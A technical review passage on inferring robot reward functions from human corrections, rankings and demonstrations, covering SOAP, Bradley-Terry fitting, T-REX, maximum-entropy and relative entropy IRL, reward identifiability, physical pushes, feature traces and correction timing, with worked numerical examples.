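A feature's units also affect the reward. If a designer switches from metres to centimetres, the feature's values and its weight both become 100 times larger, so its contribution to the reward becomes 10,000 times larger. Losey and colleagues scale their features to between 0 and 1, which would be sensible for SOAP too.

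Separating features that change together is also hard when corrections are much more specific. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tried to teach a robot arm to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, and none of the four models they tested could learn from this that only the laptop mattered. They then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. One model learned roughly the right feature from these edits.

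The successful model used hand-built descriptions of where the gripper was relative to each object. Two models that learned such relations marked too wide an area as undesirable, although they were better at learning that the laptop mattered only when the robot was carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues generated all the training examples themselves, so it is not yet clear how well other people would generate them. A whole episode of pole balancing changes even more features at once than moving an arm, so SOAP should be at least as prone to this confusion.

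### The missing normalizing constant

Bajcsy and colleagues' robot had planned the best trajectory for its current weights, so they could approximate the constant that makes their model's probabilities add up to 1. SOAP uses the cart's previous episode instead of that plan, so the approximation isn't justified here. The values SOAP calculates aren't really probabilities. With the final weights in the four-episode example, the last comparison has a value of e¹⁰·⁸, about 49,000, before the distance term reduces it.

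A preference between two episodes has only two possible outcomes, so the normalizing constant is easy to calculate. T-REX uses the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, applied to the difference between the two episodes' returns with β = 1.

When a learner fits this model by gradient steps, each comparison moves the weights in the same direction as in SOAP, but by an amount scaled by 1 − P(the teacher's verdict). The updates therefore shrink as the weights get better at predicting the verdict. SOAP makes a full-size update for every comparison, even if the weights already predict the verdict.

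This can leave SOAP with a reward that contradicts the teacher. Suppose three episodes have the features (10, 4), (16, 2) and (15, 4), and the teacher says each is better than the one before. SOAP's weights are 0.1 × (5, 0) = (0.5, 0), which give returns of 5, 8 and 7.5, so the third episode ranks below the second. Weights of (1, 1) would give 14, 18 and 19, which agrees with the teacher's ranking.

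The Bradley-Terry model can correct the mistake. At SOAP's weights, the comparison SOAP already gets right affects the next step with a strength of about 0.05, and the one it gets wrong with a strength of about 0.62. The next step therefore lowers the first weight a little and raises the second, and with enough steps the weights fit both verdicts. The first Bradley-Terry step from weights of 0, where every probability is one half, points in the same direction as SOAP's update, so SOAP is in effect a standard method stopped after one step.

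Sometimes one step is enough. In their *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, Bruna and Hsu (2025) describe an estimator that multiplies each input vector by its label and averages the results. SOAP does the same, up to scale, with changes in features as inputs and verdicts as labels. The estimator recovers the direction of the true weights under three conditions:

- The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so they have no overall trend, and the features are independent and equally variable.
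- The labels tend to rise with the true score. Random mistakes are acceptable if they occur at a constant rate below one half.
- There are many more samples than features, because the squared relative error is roughly the number of features divided by the number of samples.

A teaching session is unlikely to meet the first condition, since the features tend to improve together. It may not meet the last one either. The robot arm's 40 episodes provided only 38 comparisons, because the first episode of each run had no earlier one to compare with. COACH used 256 features for the cart's policy, and a reward with that many features would need far more than 38 comparisons.

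This is the easiest of SOAP's weaknesses to fix, because anyone who has kept the episodes and the teacher's verdicts can fit the Bradley-Terry model to them without further input.

T-REX also makes more use of each trajectory. In the simulated robot experiments, Brown and colleagues had at most 40 trajectories per task, but they trained on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments, labelling each segment by the rank of the trajectory it came from. Some labels are wrong, because a bad trajectory can contain a good segment. But all the segments have the same length, so none can score higher just by lasting longer.

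Using T-REX on a COACH session would require a ranking of all the episodes, which verdicts on neighbouring episodes don't always provide. In the four-episode example, the teacher never said whether the third episode was better than the first. If every verdict is "better", the ranking is complete, so a smooth session is the most convenient kind for T-REX, although it provides the least information for SOAP.

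### Steady improvement

SOAP depends less on steady improvement than on its other assumptions, because the teacher can report a setback. The teacher also only has to put two episodes in order, so the learner need not improve at a constant rate. *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (2020) supports this choice in a related problem, which involves ordering moments within one demonstration. In a grid world, learning rewards under the assumption that they increase at a constant rate led to worse policies than assuming only that states generally improve over time.

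In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards. When they assume only that the learner's average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks towards zero, the observer can find actions nearly as good as the learner's, but no method can guarantee to recover the reward values. Recovery becomes possible if the learner follows the noisy choice model described earlier and its estimates of the values converge to the truth.

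A COACH learner follows advice instead of pursuing a reward of its own, so it fits neither description. For the same reason, COACH cannot directly use the approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), which looks for the reward that explains each change in a learner's policy. COACH could record those changes, but the teacher's keypresses explain them. The teacher's verdicts give SOAP information that the observers in both of these problems lack. The verdicts are most useful when the teacher is willing to say that an episode went badly.

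## Inferring the reward from demonstrations instead

In IRL, the teacher performs the task and doesn't need to judge or correct anything. The people observed may not know they are teaching. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate drivers' route preferences. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

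The drawback of demonstrations is that someone must be able to do the task. If nobody can, the last episode of a COACH session can serve as the demonstration.

### Rewards that make a demonstration optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the problem. In the simplest case, the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's action in every state. Let R list the reward of each state, let P_π hold the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy, and let P_a hold the same probabilities for some other action a. The policy is optimal if

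(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the return the demonstrator can expect from that state. The condition requires the average value of the next state to be at least as high after the demonstrator's action as after any other action.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds. Every behaviour is then optimal, including the demonstrator's, so the reward is useless for training. The same happens if every state has the same reward and the task never ends.

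Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. For each state, they measure the margin by which the demonstrated action beats the best alternative. They maximize the sum of these margins minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, with an upper limit on any single reward. This excludes the zero reward whenever another reward gives wider margins, but the designer chose to prefer wide margins and small rewards without any evidence from the demonstrator.

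### Matching features

With a linear reward, a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without finding the right weights. The expected return is the weighted sum of the expected feature totals, so if the learner's totals match the demonstrator's, their returns are equal whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea and proved that it comes close to the demonstrator's performance, even though it may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

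Many different policies can produce the same feature totals, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as undecided as possible, which means it has the highest entropy. When actions have predictable results, that distribution is

P(ζ | w) = exp(w·Φ(ζ)) / Z(w)

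where Φ(ζ) holds the feature totals of trajectory ζ, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisy choice model from earlier, with β = 1 and every possible trajectory as an option. To fit the weights, the learner repeatedly moves them in the direction

(average features of the demonstrations) − (average features the model expects)

Suppose a robot can carry a cup along three routes, A, B and C, where A is its usual route. Each route has two features, its extra distance from a laptop and its extra height, both compared with A. The feature values are A = (0, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (2, 0), and the person demonstrates C.

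With weights of zero, each route has a probability of one third, and the expected features are (1, 0.33). The demonstration has features (2, 0), so the first step moves the weights in the direction (1, −0.33). Taking that step in full raises the probability of C from 33% to 71% and changes the expected features to (1.62, 0.19).

The zero reward no longer fits, because a person with no preference would choose C only a third of the time. But the weights would now keep growing, because a perfect match requires C to have a probability of 100%, which no finite weights can produce. The learner therefore needs a limit or a penalty on their size.

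Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using about a fifth of the usable trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing. They described each route with 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On the test trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route. The overlap was 72% for the route with the shortest expected time and 75% for maximum margin planning, the IRL method that Jain and colleagues adapted for their robot comparison.

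### Relative Entropy IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL needs a model of the dynamics to calculate expected feature counts. A road map provides one for taxis, but the learner on the cart has none. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) instead estimates these counts from sampled trajectories.

Their method starts from a reference distribution Q, which describes the trajectories that some baseline policy would produce. It looks for the distribution P that stays closest to Q while matching each demonstrated feature i to within a tolerance εᵢ. The measure of closeness is the relative entropy, Σ P(ζ) ln(P(ζ)/Q(ζ)). The solution is

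P(ζ | w) = Q(ζ)·exp(w·Φ(ζ)) / Z(w)

If Q is the same for all trajectories, this is the maximum-entropy formula. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) derives both methods from one formulation.

The gradient for each weight is the demonstrated feature minus the expected one, as before, minus εᵢ if the weight is positive or plus εᵢ if it is negative. The εᵢ term pulls weights towards zero and stops them from growing without limit. The tolerance εᵢ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so it is about three times larger for one demonstration than for ten.

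To estimate the expected features, the learner runs any policy it likes and weights each sampled trajectory in proportion to

(U(ζ) / π(ζ))·exp(w·Φ(ζ))

U(ζ) is the probability that the baseline policy would choose the actions in the trajectory, and π(ζ) is the same probability for the sampling policy. The physics of the cart affects both policies in the same way, so it cancels out of the ratio and the learner doesn't need a model of it.

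Boularias and colleagues compared Relative Entropy IRL with maximum-entropy IRL on a 50-by-50 grid, using ten demonstrations and random starting positions. Maximum-entropy IRL first had to learn a model of the dynamics from samples. The model was inaccurate, and the method missed the high reward at the goal. Relative Entropy IRL found a reward similar to the true one with only ten sampled trajectories. On a simulated racetrack, where every run began at the same line and an accurate model was easier to learn, both methods did well.

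The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal, since the method only has to match the features of their behaviour. But if they did the task badly, the recovered reward will tend to explain that bad behaviour.

### What more demonstrations cannot settle

Collecting more demonstrations makes the estimate of the demonstrator's policy more accurate, but the reward can remain ambiguous even when the policy is known exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analysed this for demonstrators who randomize their actions as in the maximum-entropy model. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits such a policy. Leaving out the dependence on time, it is

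r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ·E[ν(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The function ν can assign any number to each state, and each choice gives a different reward that produces exactly the same behaviour.

Suppose a demonstrator goes left 88% of the time and right 12%. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is about 2, so going left must be worth 2 points more in the long run. We can't tell from the demonstrations whether those points come immediately or in the states that follow.

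The part of the formula containing ν is an example of potential shaping. Suppose a robot's reward is changed so that it gains 5 extra points for entering a corridor and loses 5 for leaving. Without discounting, every route that ends outside the corridor has the same total as before, so the best route doesn't change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed dynamics and starting conditions, the only changes to a reward that preserve the optimal behaviour in this model are potential shaping and changes in situations that the optimal policy never reaches.

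These ambiguities are harmless until conditions change. If someone blocks the corridor's exit, the shaped reward gives 5 points to a robot that gets stuck inside.

Outside information can remove the ambiguity. Economists study the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that the economists' standard model is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL. Economists attribute the randomness in people's choices to private changes in taste, while IRL researchers attribute it to a preference for varied actions. The observed choices are consistent with both explanations. One classical solution is to use an anchor action, whose reward is known in every state. For instance, if doing nothing always earns 0, this determines ν, and the formula gives the reward of every other action.

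Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features also removes much of the ambiguity, because a shaped reward usually can't be written as a weighted sum of the same features. But the result then depends on the designer's choice of features, which may be wrong.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. An extra point per step would change nothing for Celemin and Kober's robot arm, whose episodes all had the same length. On the cart, it would turn a reward of 0 everywhere, from which an agent can learn nothing, into the engineered reward.

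### Comparing a demonstration with a correction

A demonstration implies that its trajectory is at least as good as every alternative, while a correction implies only that the new trajectory is at least as good as the one it replaced.

In the example of the three routes for the cup, multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which route is best. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, and at first any direction in the full 360 degrees is possible.

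| Evidence | What it implies about the weights | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of C | w₁ ≥ 0 and w₁ ≥ w₂ | 135° |
| Correction from A to B | w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 | 180° |
| Corrections from A to B and from B to C | w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 and w₁ ≥ w₂ | 90° |

A demonstration reveals more than a single correction but less than the two corrections together. The two corrections rank all three routes, while the demonstration identifies the best one but doesn't show whether A or B is worse. The gap widens with more routes. Knowing the best of ten routes gives nine comparisons, while a complete ranking gives 45.

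The advantage disappears when the person has options the learner never tried. Suppose there is a fourth route, D = (2, −2), which is as far from the laptop as C but carries the cup lower. If the person could have taken D and still demonstrated C, they don't prefer a lower cup, so w₂ ≥ 0. The demonstration then leaves only 45 degrees of possible reward directions, while the two corrections still leave 90. D is the best route for half of the directions the corrections leave, and reinforcement learning on a reward from that half would train the robot to take D, which nobody approved.

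The order of imperfect attempts is also uninformative if they all differ in the same way. Ten corrections that each move the cup further from the laptop without changing its height leave a 180-degree range of possible reward directions, the same as one correction would. Corrections are most useful when they change different features at different times and end near the best behaviour.

### How many options the person had

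In the choice model of Jeon and colleagues, a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories. An "improvement" is a choice between two options, the robot's trajectory and the person's better version. SOAP's comparisons between episodes also have two options. In the limit where β grows without bound, the person always chooses the best option and the model produces the inequalities in the table.

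Jeon and colleagues use the word "correction" for a push chosen from all the pushes the person could have made. This is a stronger reading, and it can go wrong when someone improves a trajectory in stages. Suppose a person could move a cup from A to either B or C with one push. If they push it to B, the learner infers that B is at least as good as C. If they then push it from B to C, the learner infers that C is at least as good as B. Both can be true only if B and C have equal reward. Jain and colleagues' robot had a similar problem when it treated each improved path as the best possible one.

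A demonstration carries more information than a correction because the learner assumes that the demonstrator compared their behavior with everything else they could have done. This assumption also makes the inference more vulnerable to human error. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews evidence that people's decisions systematically depart from rational choice. A demonstrator may take a familiar route without considering route D.

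Demonstrations and corrections can work well together. If the person's choices are independent given the reward, the learner can multiply their probabilities, whatever form each choice takes. Jeon and colleagues also let a learner choose which kind of feedback to request, based on how much information it expected to gain. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining it. A fair choice would also account for how much of the person's time each kind of feedback takes, which Jeon and colleagues say is easy to add.

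Metz and colleagues turn both corrections and demonstrations into pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them. They treat a correction as better than the behaviour it improves and a demonstration as better than random behaviour, so the two kinds of feedback differ mainly in what they are compared with. For demonstrations, random behaviour worked better as the comparison than other imperfect behaviour did.

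### Three differences that often get mixed up

Comparisons between corrections and IRL often combine three separate questions. Is the input absolute, such as "do this", or relative, such as "this is better than that"? Does the teacher respond while the learner practises, or supply all the data beforehand? Must the teacher be good at the task?

| Method | Input | Collection | What the teacher must be able to do |
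|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Absolute: whole trajectories | Batch | Perform the task well |
| DAgger | Absolute: the right action in each state | Interactive | Know the right action |
| COACH | Relative: more or less | Interactive | Notice which way an action is wrong |
| T-REX | Relative: a ranking of trajectories | Batch | Tell better runs from worse ones |

COACH and maximum-entropy IRL differ in all three ways, so if one does better, we can't tell why from the result alone. A fairer test of relative and absolute input would give both methods the same recorded trajectories. Relative Entropy IRL makes this possible because it can reuse the record of a COACH session.

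### Learning from ranked or imperfect demonstrations

The boundary between the two approaches has blurred. T-REX, for example, is presented as IRL and uses demonstrations, but it learns the reward by comparing them. It uses their ranking to infer that whatever improved from the worst run to the best should improve further, so the learner can outperform all the demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL has no ranking to use, so when given only mediocre runs, it tends to reward whatever happened most often in them.

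Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that the theory behind the ranking-based method T-REX and its successor D-REX guarantees better performance under certain conditions, but doesn't guarantee that they recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal. A ranking also doesn't help if the demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different parts of the task.

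Their alternative gives each demonstrator k an allowed shortfall εₖ and keeps only the rewards under which

(best possible return) − (demonstrator k's return) ≤ εₖ

for every demonstrator. Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards, even if no one performs the whole task well. A constant reward still satisfies every condition, so Kim and colleagues choose the remaining reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy.

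They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and otherwise took the best ordinary route. The measure was how far the truly best policy fell short under the recovered reward, so 0 is ideal:

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed shortfalls | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved as demonstrators were added, because each one still missed 19 of the 20 shortcuts. Kim and colleagues left ranking methods out of these results because those methods performed worse than the other two in this setting and needed the demonstrators to have an order, which they didn't. Kim and colleagues also proved that on some datasets, both maximum-entropy and ranking methods can remain wrong by a fixed amount even when the error of their own method is arbitrarily small.

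Their method needs an upper limit on how bad each demonstrator is. When these limits are unknown, as they often are, the designer has to tune them by trial and error. In a COACH session, a teacher can easily say that one episode was better than another, but would struggle to say how far each fell short of perfection.

### Treating a COACH session as demonstrations

Celemin and Kober propose applying Relative Entropy IRL to the record of a COACH session, with the last episode as the expert demonstration and the earlier ones as the sampled trajectories. The algorithm then searches for reward weights that separate the final behaviour from the earlier attempts. The teacher does not have to judge the behaviour during the session, and like SOAP, the method does not use the keypresses themselves.

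A proposed variant uses the teacher's judgements to set the reference distribution Q. The judgements are the same +1 and −1 as in SOAP, with 0 for the first episode. The learner ranks each episode by the running total of judgements, adding the same number to every total so that the lowest rank is 1. An episode's reference probability is its rank divided by the sum of the ranks.

Suppose five episodes receive the judgements 0, +1, +1, −1 and +1, and a sixth is the expert demonstration. All six episodes are the same length, and the two features are accuracy and smoothness.

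| Episode | Judgement | Running total | Rank | Reference probability | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/11 | (0, 4) |
| 2 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 2/11 | (4, 4) |
| 3 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 3/11 | (8, 2) |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2/11 | (6, 4) |
| 5 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 3/11 | (9, 2) |
| Expert | not used | not used | not used | not used | (9, 6) |

If the weights start at zero and there is no tolerance, the first step changes them by the expert's features minus the average features of the other episodes. If all five episodes had equal probability, this change would be (3.6, 2.8), and accuracy would matter more. With probabilities based on the ranks, it is (2.5, 3.1), and smoothness matters more. The better episodes were already accurate, so smoothness distinguishes the expert from them. Celemin and Kober intended the ranking to focus the algorithm on such details.

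This is an unusual way to use a preference. In T-REX, a high rank is evidence that an episode's features deserve reward, whereas here the learner subtracts more of those features when the rank is higher. The method compares the earlier episodes only with the expert, so their returns may not follow the teacher's ordering. After the first step with ranks, the fourth episode has a return of 27.6 and the third has 26.5, although the teacher ranked the fourth lower.

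The ranks also depend on the assumption that every judgement represents the same amount of progress, which Celemin and Kober call a strong assumption. In the example, the third and fifth episodes tie, although the teacher never compared them. The paper numbers the episodes differently in its text and equations, so it is unclear whether the expert episode should also receive a rank.

Both versions depend heavily on the last episode. Relative Entropy IRL normally averages several demonstrations, but here any quirk of a single run becomes part of the goal. If the teacher stopped because they were tired, that run may not be a very good demonstration. COACH sessions also don't fit the original sampling formula well, because it requires the probability of each sampled action under the policy that produced it, but a COACH policy outputs a single action and changes with every correction. Celemin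 and Kober refer to an earlier table-tennis study for the implementation and don't discuss this problem.

Boularias and colleagues derived their method for trajectories of a fixed length, which suits the robot arm but not the cart. With cart episodes of different lengths, the method could reward tilt for the same reason as SOAP.

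## When corrections mislead the learner

A push on a robot arm corrects one moment of its motion, so it is more specific than a judgment of a whole episode. But people rarely push exactly as they intend. Someone who pushes the arm to lower a cup may also tilt the cup by accident, and the update for pushes described earlier would change the learned reward as if the tilt were deliberate.

### One push changes several features

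Suppose a robot tracks a cup's height and tilt, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and starts with a weight of 0 for each. A push lowers the height by 0.3 and increases the tilt by 0.1. With a step size of 1, the ordinary update sets the height weight to −0.3 and the tilt weight to 0.1, so the robot gains reward by tilting the cup.

Losey and colleagues tried to prevent this by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at a time. To find out which one, the robot could calculate how the features of its best path would shift if it slightly changed the weight of feature i. If Jᵢ is the direction of that shift and ΔΦ is the change the push produced, then

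P(ΔΦ | the person meant feature i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ·ΔΦ|)

Calculating Jᵢ takes too long during a push, so the method assumes that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. It therefore updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the height weight still falls to −0.3, but the tilt weight stays at 0. A person who also wants to change the tilt can push again.

In a simulation, a person wanted the robot to carry coffee closer to the table but tended to accidentally pull the robot towards their body. They had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight in its reward function, and 3.56 when it updated only one. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two update rules gave the same results.

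Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm carrying a cup. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, but the researchers did not tell them how to teach it. The table shows how updating one weight compared with updating all of them:

| Measure | Only the height weight was wrong | Both weights were wrong |
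|---|---|---|
| Agreement between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Final error in the cup's angle | Smaller | Smaller |
| Final error in the cup's height | Larger (p < 0.001) | Smaller (p < 0.0001) |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The rule protected the angle weight when it was already correct, but made it harder to fix the height, possibly because some pushes meant for the height changed the angle more, and the rule then ignored their effect on height. Participants said the robot learned the wrong thing less often with the one-feature rule, but the rule did not reduce how long or how hard they pushed. The robot had only three features, all easy to understand, so the study provides little evidence of how the rule would work with dozens.

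### The person cares about something the robot doesn't track

If a robot has no feature for the cup's angle, a push that straightens the cup can only change the weights of other features. The robot may conclude that the person wants the cup at a different height.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, try to detect pushes that the robot's known features can't explain. The robot estimates β, the choice model's coefficient for how reliably a person picks the better option, from the person's behaviour. Other methods fix β in advance. A low estimate suggests such a push.

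For demonstrations, the robot can calculate the probability of every combination of weights and β afterwards. That is too slow during a push, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They look for the weakest push that would have produced the same change in the known features, and compare it with the real one:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the weakest equivalent push, k is the number of joints, and λ sets the penalty on effort.

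Suppose a seven-joint arm tracks only height, and λ is 1. Someone pushes almost straight down with a strength of 5, when a push of 4.9 would have lowered the arm just as far. The estimate is 7/(2 × (25 − 24.01)), or about 3.5. Another person also pushes with a strength of 5, but mostly sideways, and lowers the arm only as far as a downward push of 1 would have. The estimate is 7/(2 × (25 − 1)), or about 0.15. The second person was probably not trying to change the height.

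To decide what counts as low, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct. Pushes about a known feature had significantly higher estimates than pushes about an unknown one. These recordings let the robot turn a new estimate into a probability p that its features explain the push. The update becomes

w ← w + η·p·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

If p is 1, this is the ordinary update. If p is 0, the robot still gives way to the push but learns nothing from it.

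Another 12 people corrected the height or angle of a cup, and the robot had a feature for the relevant property in only half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, the robot's motion was significantly closer to the desired motion with the new update than with the ordinary one (p = 0.001), but the robot still didn't learn what participants wanted because it had no way to represent it. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new update.

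The estimate can be too high or too low. In a related test, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was low, as it should have been. From another, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which the robot did track, and it inferred with high confidence that those people were protecting the laptop.

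The opposite error occurred when people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but the highest-scoring path dropped straight to the table and stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot's features seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly. The robot found the right weights when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

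A more flexible reward model makes missing features harder to detect, because it can fit some reward to almost any single push. Bobu and colleagues also point out that a low estimate can mean that the person doesn't behave as the choice model assumes, even if the reward model includes all the right features.

### Teaching a new feature

Once the robot detects a push it can't explain, it can ask the person for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) introduced a kind of input for this called a feature trace, in which the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "close to the laptop", they might start with the gripper above the laptop and pull it away until they feel comfortable with the distance.

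The method, FERL, trains a neural network that gives each state a score between 0 and 1 for the new feature. It applies the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of states within a trace, using these scores in place of rewards. Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher score than every later one, so a short trace provides a lot of training data. Traces in the experiments averaged 39 states, and ten traces of that length contain 7,410 ordered pairs. FERL adds 90 more pairs to make the starting states of different traces score about the same as each other, and to do the same for the end states.

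The robot then adds the feature to its reward with a weight of 0. It returns to the push that it couldn't explain and uses the ordinary update to set the feature's weight from that push.

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a version of maximum-entropy IRL that learns the reward with a neural network. An expert provided either feature traces or demonstrations for three tasks, each with one missing feature. Both methods could use the features the robot already had, and the demonstrations contained more states than the traces. FERL learned rewards closer to the true reward, whether the expert gave few examples or the maximum of ten, and the paths the robot planned with those rewards scored higher under the true reward. More demonstrations might have closed the gap, but they would have taken more of the expert's time.

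A trace has two advantages over a demonstration here. It shows states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as those directly above the laptop, and it concerns only one feature, while a demonstration has to show both what matters and how much each thing matters. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the person teaches each feature with traces, then demonstrates the whole task so that the robot can learn the weights.

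Twelve people new to FERL taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones, and rewards that used them were still more accurate than the rewards IRL learned from expert demonstrations. However, an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights, all 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. A person who stops a robot because something looks wrong first has to work out what is bothering them and then find a way to show it, which would be difficult for something as abstract as comfort.

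FERL also needs some help selecting its inputs. When the network received both the positions and the orientations of the robot's parts, it learned accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore gave it only positions for some features and only orientations for others, which already narrows what the feature could be.

### Moving the object instead of the robot

Accidental links are hard to avoid in a feature trace because moving the arm changes many features at once. Pulling it away from a laptop may also take it further from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and bend its joints differently. This is why the models that Ngui and colleagues tested couldn't use such traces to distinguish the laptop, which mattered, from the cup beside it, which did not.

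FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces) lets the person edit the scene instead of correcting the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the path length, the robot's posture and its distance from the cup stay the same, so none of them can explain the improvement.

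Only one FERRET model succeeded with these edits. For each object, it receives the gripper's position relative to that object, the object's type, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. The same network scores every object, and the highest scores have the most influence on the result. Because positions are relative, moving the laptop to the left changes the model's input in the same way as moving the gripper to the right, so the model could learn consistently from both kinds of trace. FERL's network, which receives the robot's state and the positions of the objects, did not connect the scene edits with the laptop.

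Scene edits can also express preferences unrelated to the robot's motion, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop. Making these edits in a real room could be inconvenient or dangerous, so the researchers built an extended-reality system in which people can move virtual objects or replace an empty cup with a full one.

FERRET's developers generated all the traces themselves, and they plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. Someone who moved the laptop and the cup together would bring back the original confusion.

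### What the timing of a correction says

A learner that looks only at how a person changed the robot's motion ignores the person's decision to step in. RLIF turns that decision into a penalty for the action just before it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) instead uses the timing of a correction as evidence of what the person wants the robot to do.

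One study used recordings of 120 people who had supervised a robot arm putting blocks into holes of matching colours. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed prepared motions, some of which headed for the wrong place. The recordings included 3,585 corrections.

The researchers first trained a model to predict when people would step in. The model used seven properties of the robot's motion, such as how directly the robot was heading for the goal, how steadily it moved and how early an observer could tell where it was going. It predicted interventions better than a model that used only path efficiency, which is the usual assumption in methods based on the choice model. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions, so people may pay more attention to how a robot is moving than to how far it has left to go.

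They then reversed the prediction with Bayes' rule. If every goal is equally likely at first, then

P(goal | time of intervention) ∝ P(time of intervention | goal)

Suppose the robot is heading straight for the blue hole and someone stops it early. A person who wanted the block in the blue hole would have had little reason to step in, so another hole becomes more likely to be the intended one.

Wang and colleagues combined this timing information with where the person grabbed the gripper and which direction they first moved it. For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, the combination identified the goal better than either source alone. It did worse than the spatial information alone when they included corrections from the last 10%, where the person often grabs the gripper close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people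 usually let go very near the goal. Timing is therefore mainly useful for guessing the goal before the person has finished moving the gripper.

When someone steps in also depends on what they expect from the robot. In an earlier study, the same team found that people intervened earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. A learner that ignored this could mistake high expectations for a strong dislike of the motion. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar problem with praise, which depended on the learner's earlier behavior.

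### A recovery is not a demonstration

When a person takes over partway through a task, they have to start from wherever the robot is. Their correction may be the best way out of a bad situation, or just an acceptable one, and still be far from how they would have done the whole task.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup towards a laptop, and a person grabs the arm and drags it around. The true reward gives 3 points per unit of distance from the laptop and subtracts 1 per unit of path length.

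| Path | Distance from laptop | Length | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's plan | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| The path after the correction | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| The best path from the start | 8 | 10 | 14 |

The correction is better than the plan. A learner that compares only these two paths can keep the true weights. If it treats the corrected path as an optimal demonstration, it must also believe that this path is at least as good as the best one:

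5·w_distance + 14·w_length ≥ 8·w_distance + 10·w_length

This simplifies to w_length ≥ 0.75·w_distance. Any reward that favours distance from the laptop must also favour long paths, so the robot learns to take detours because the person had to take one.

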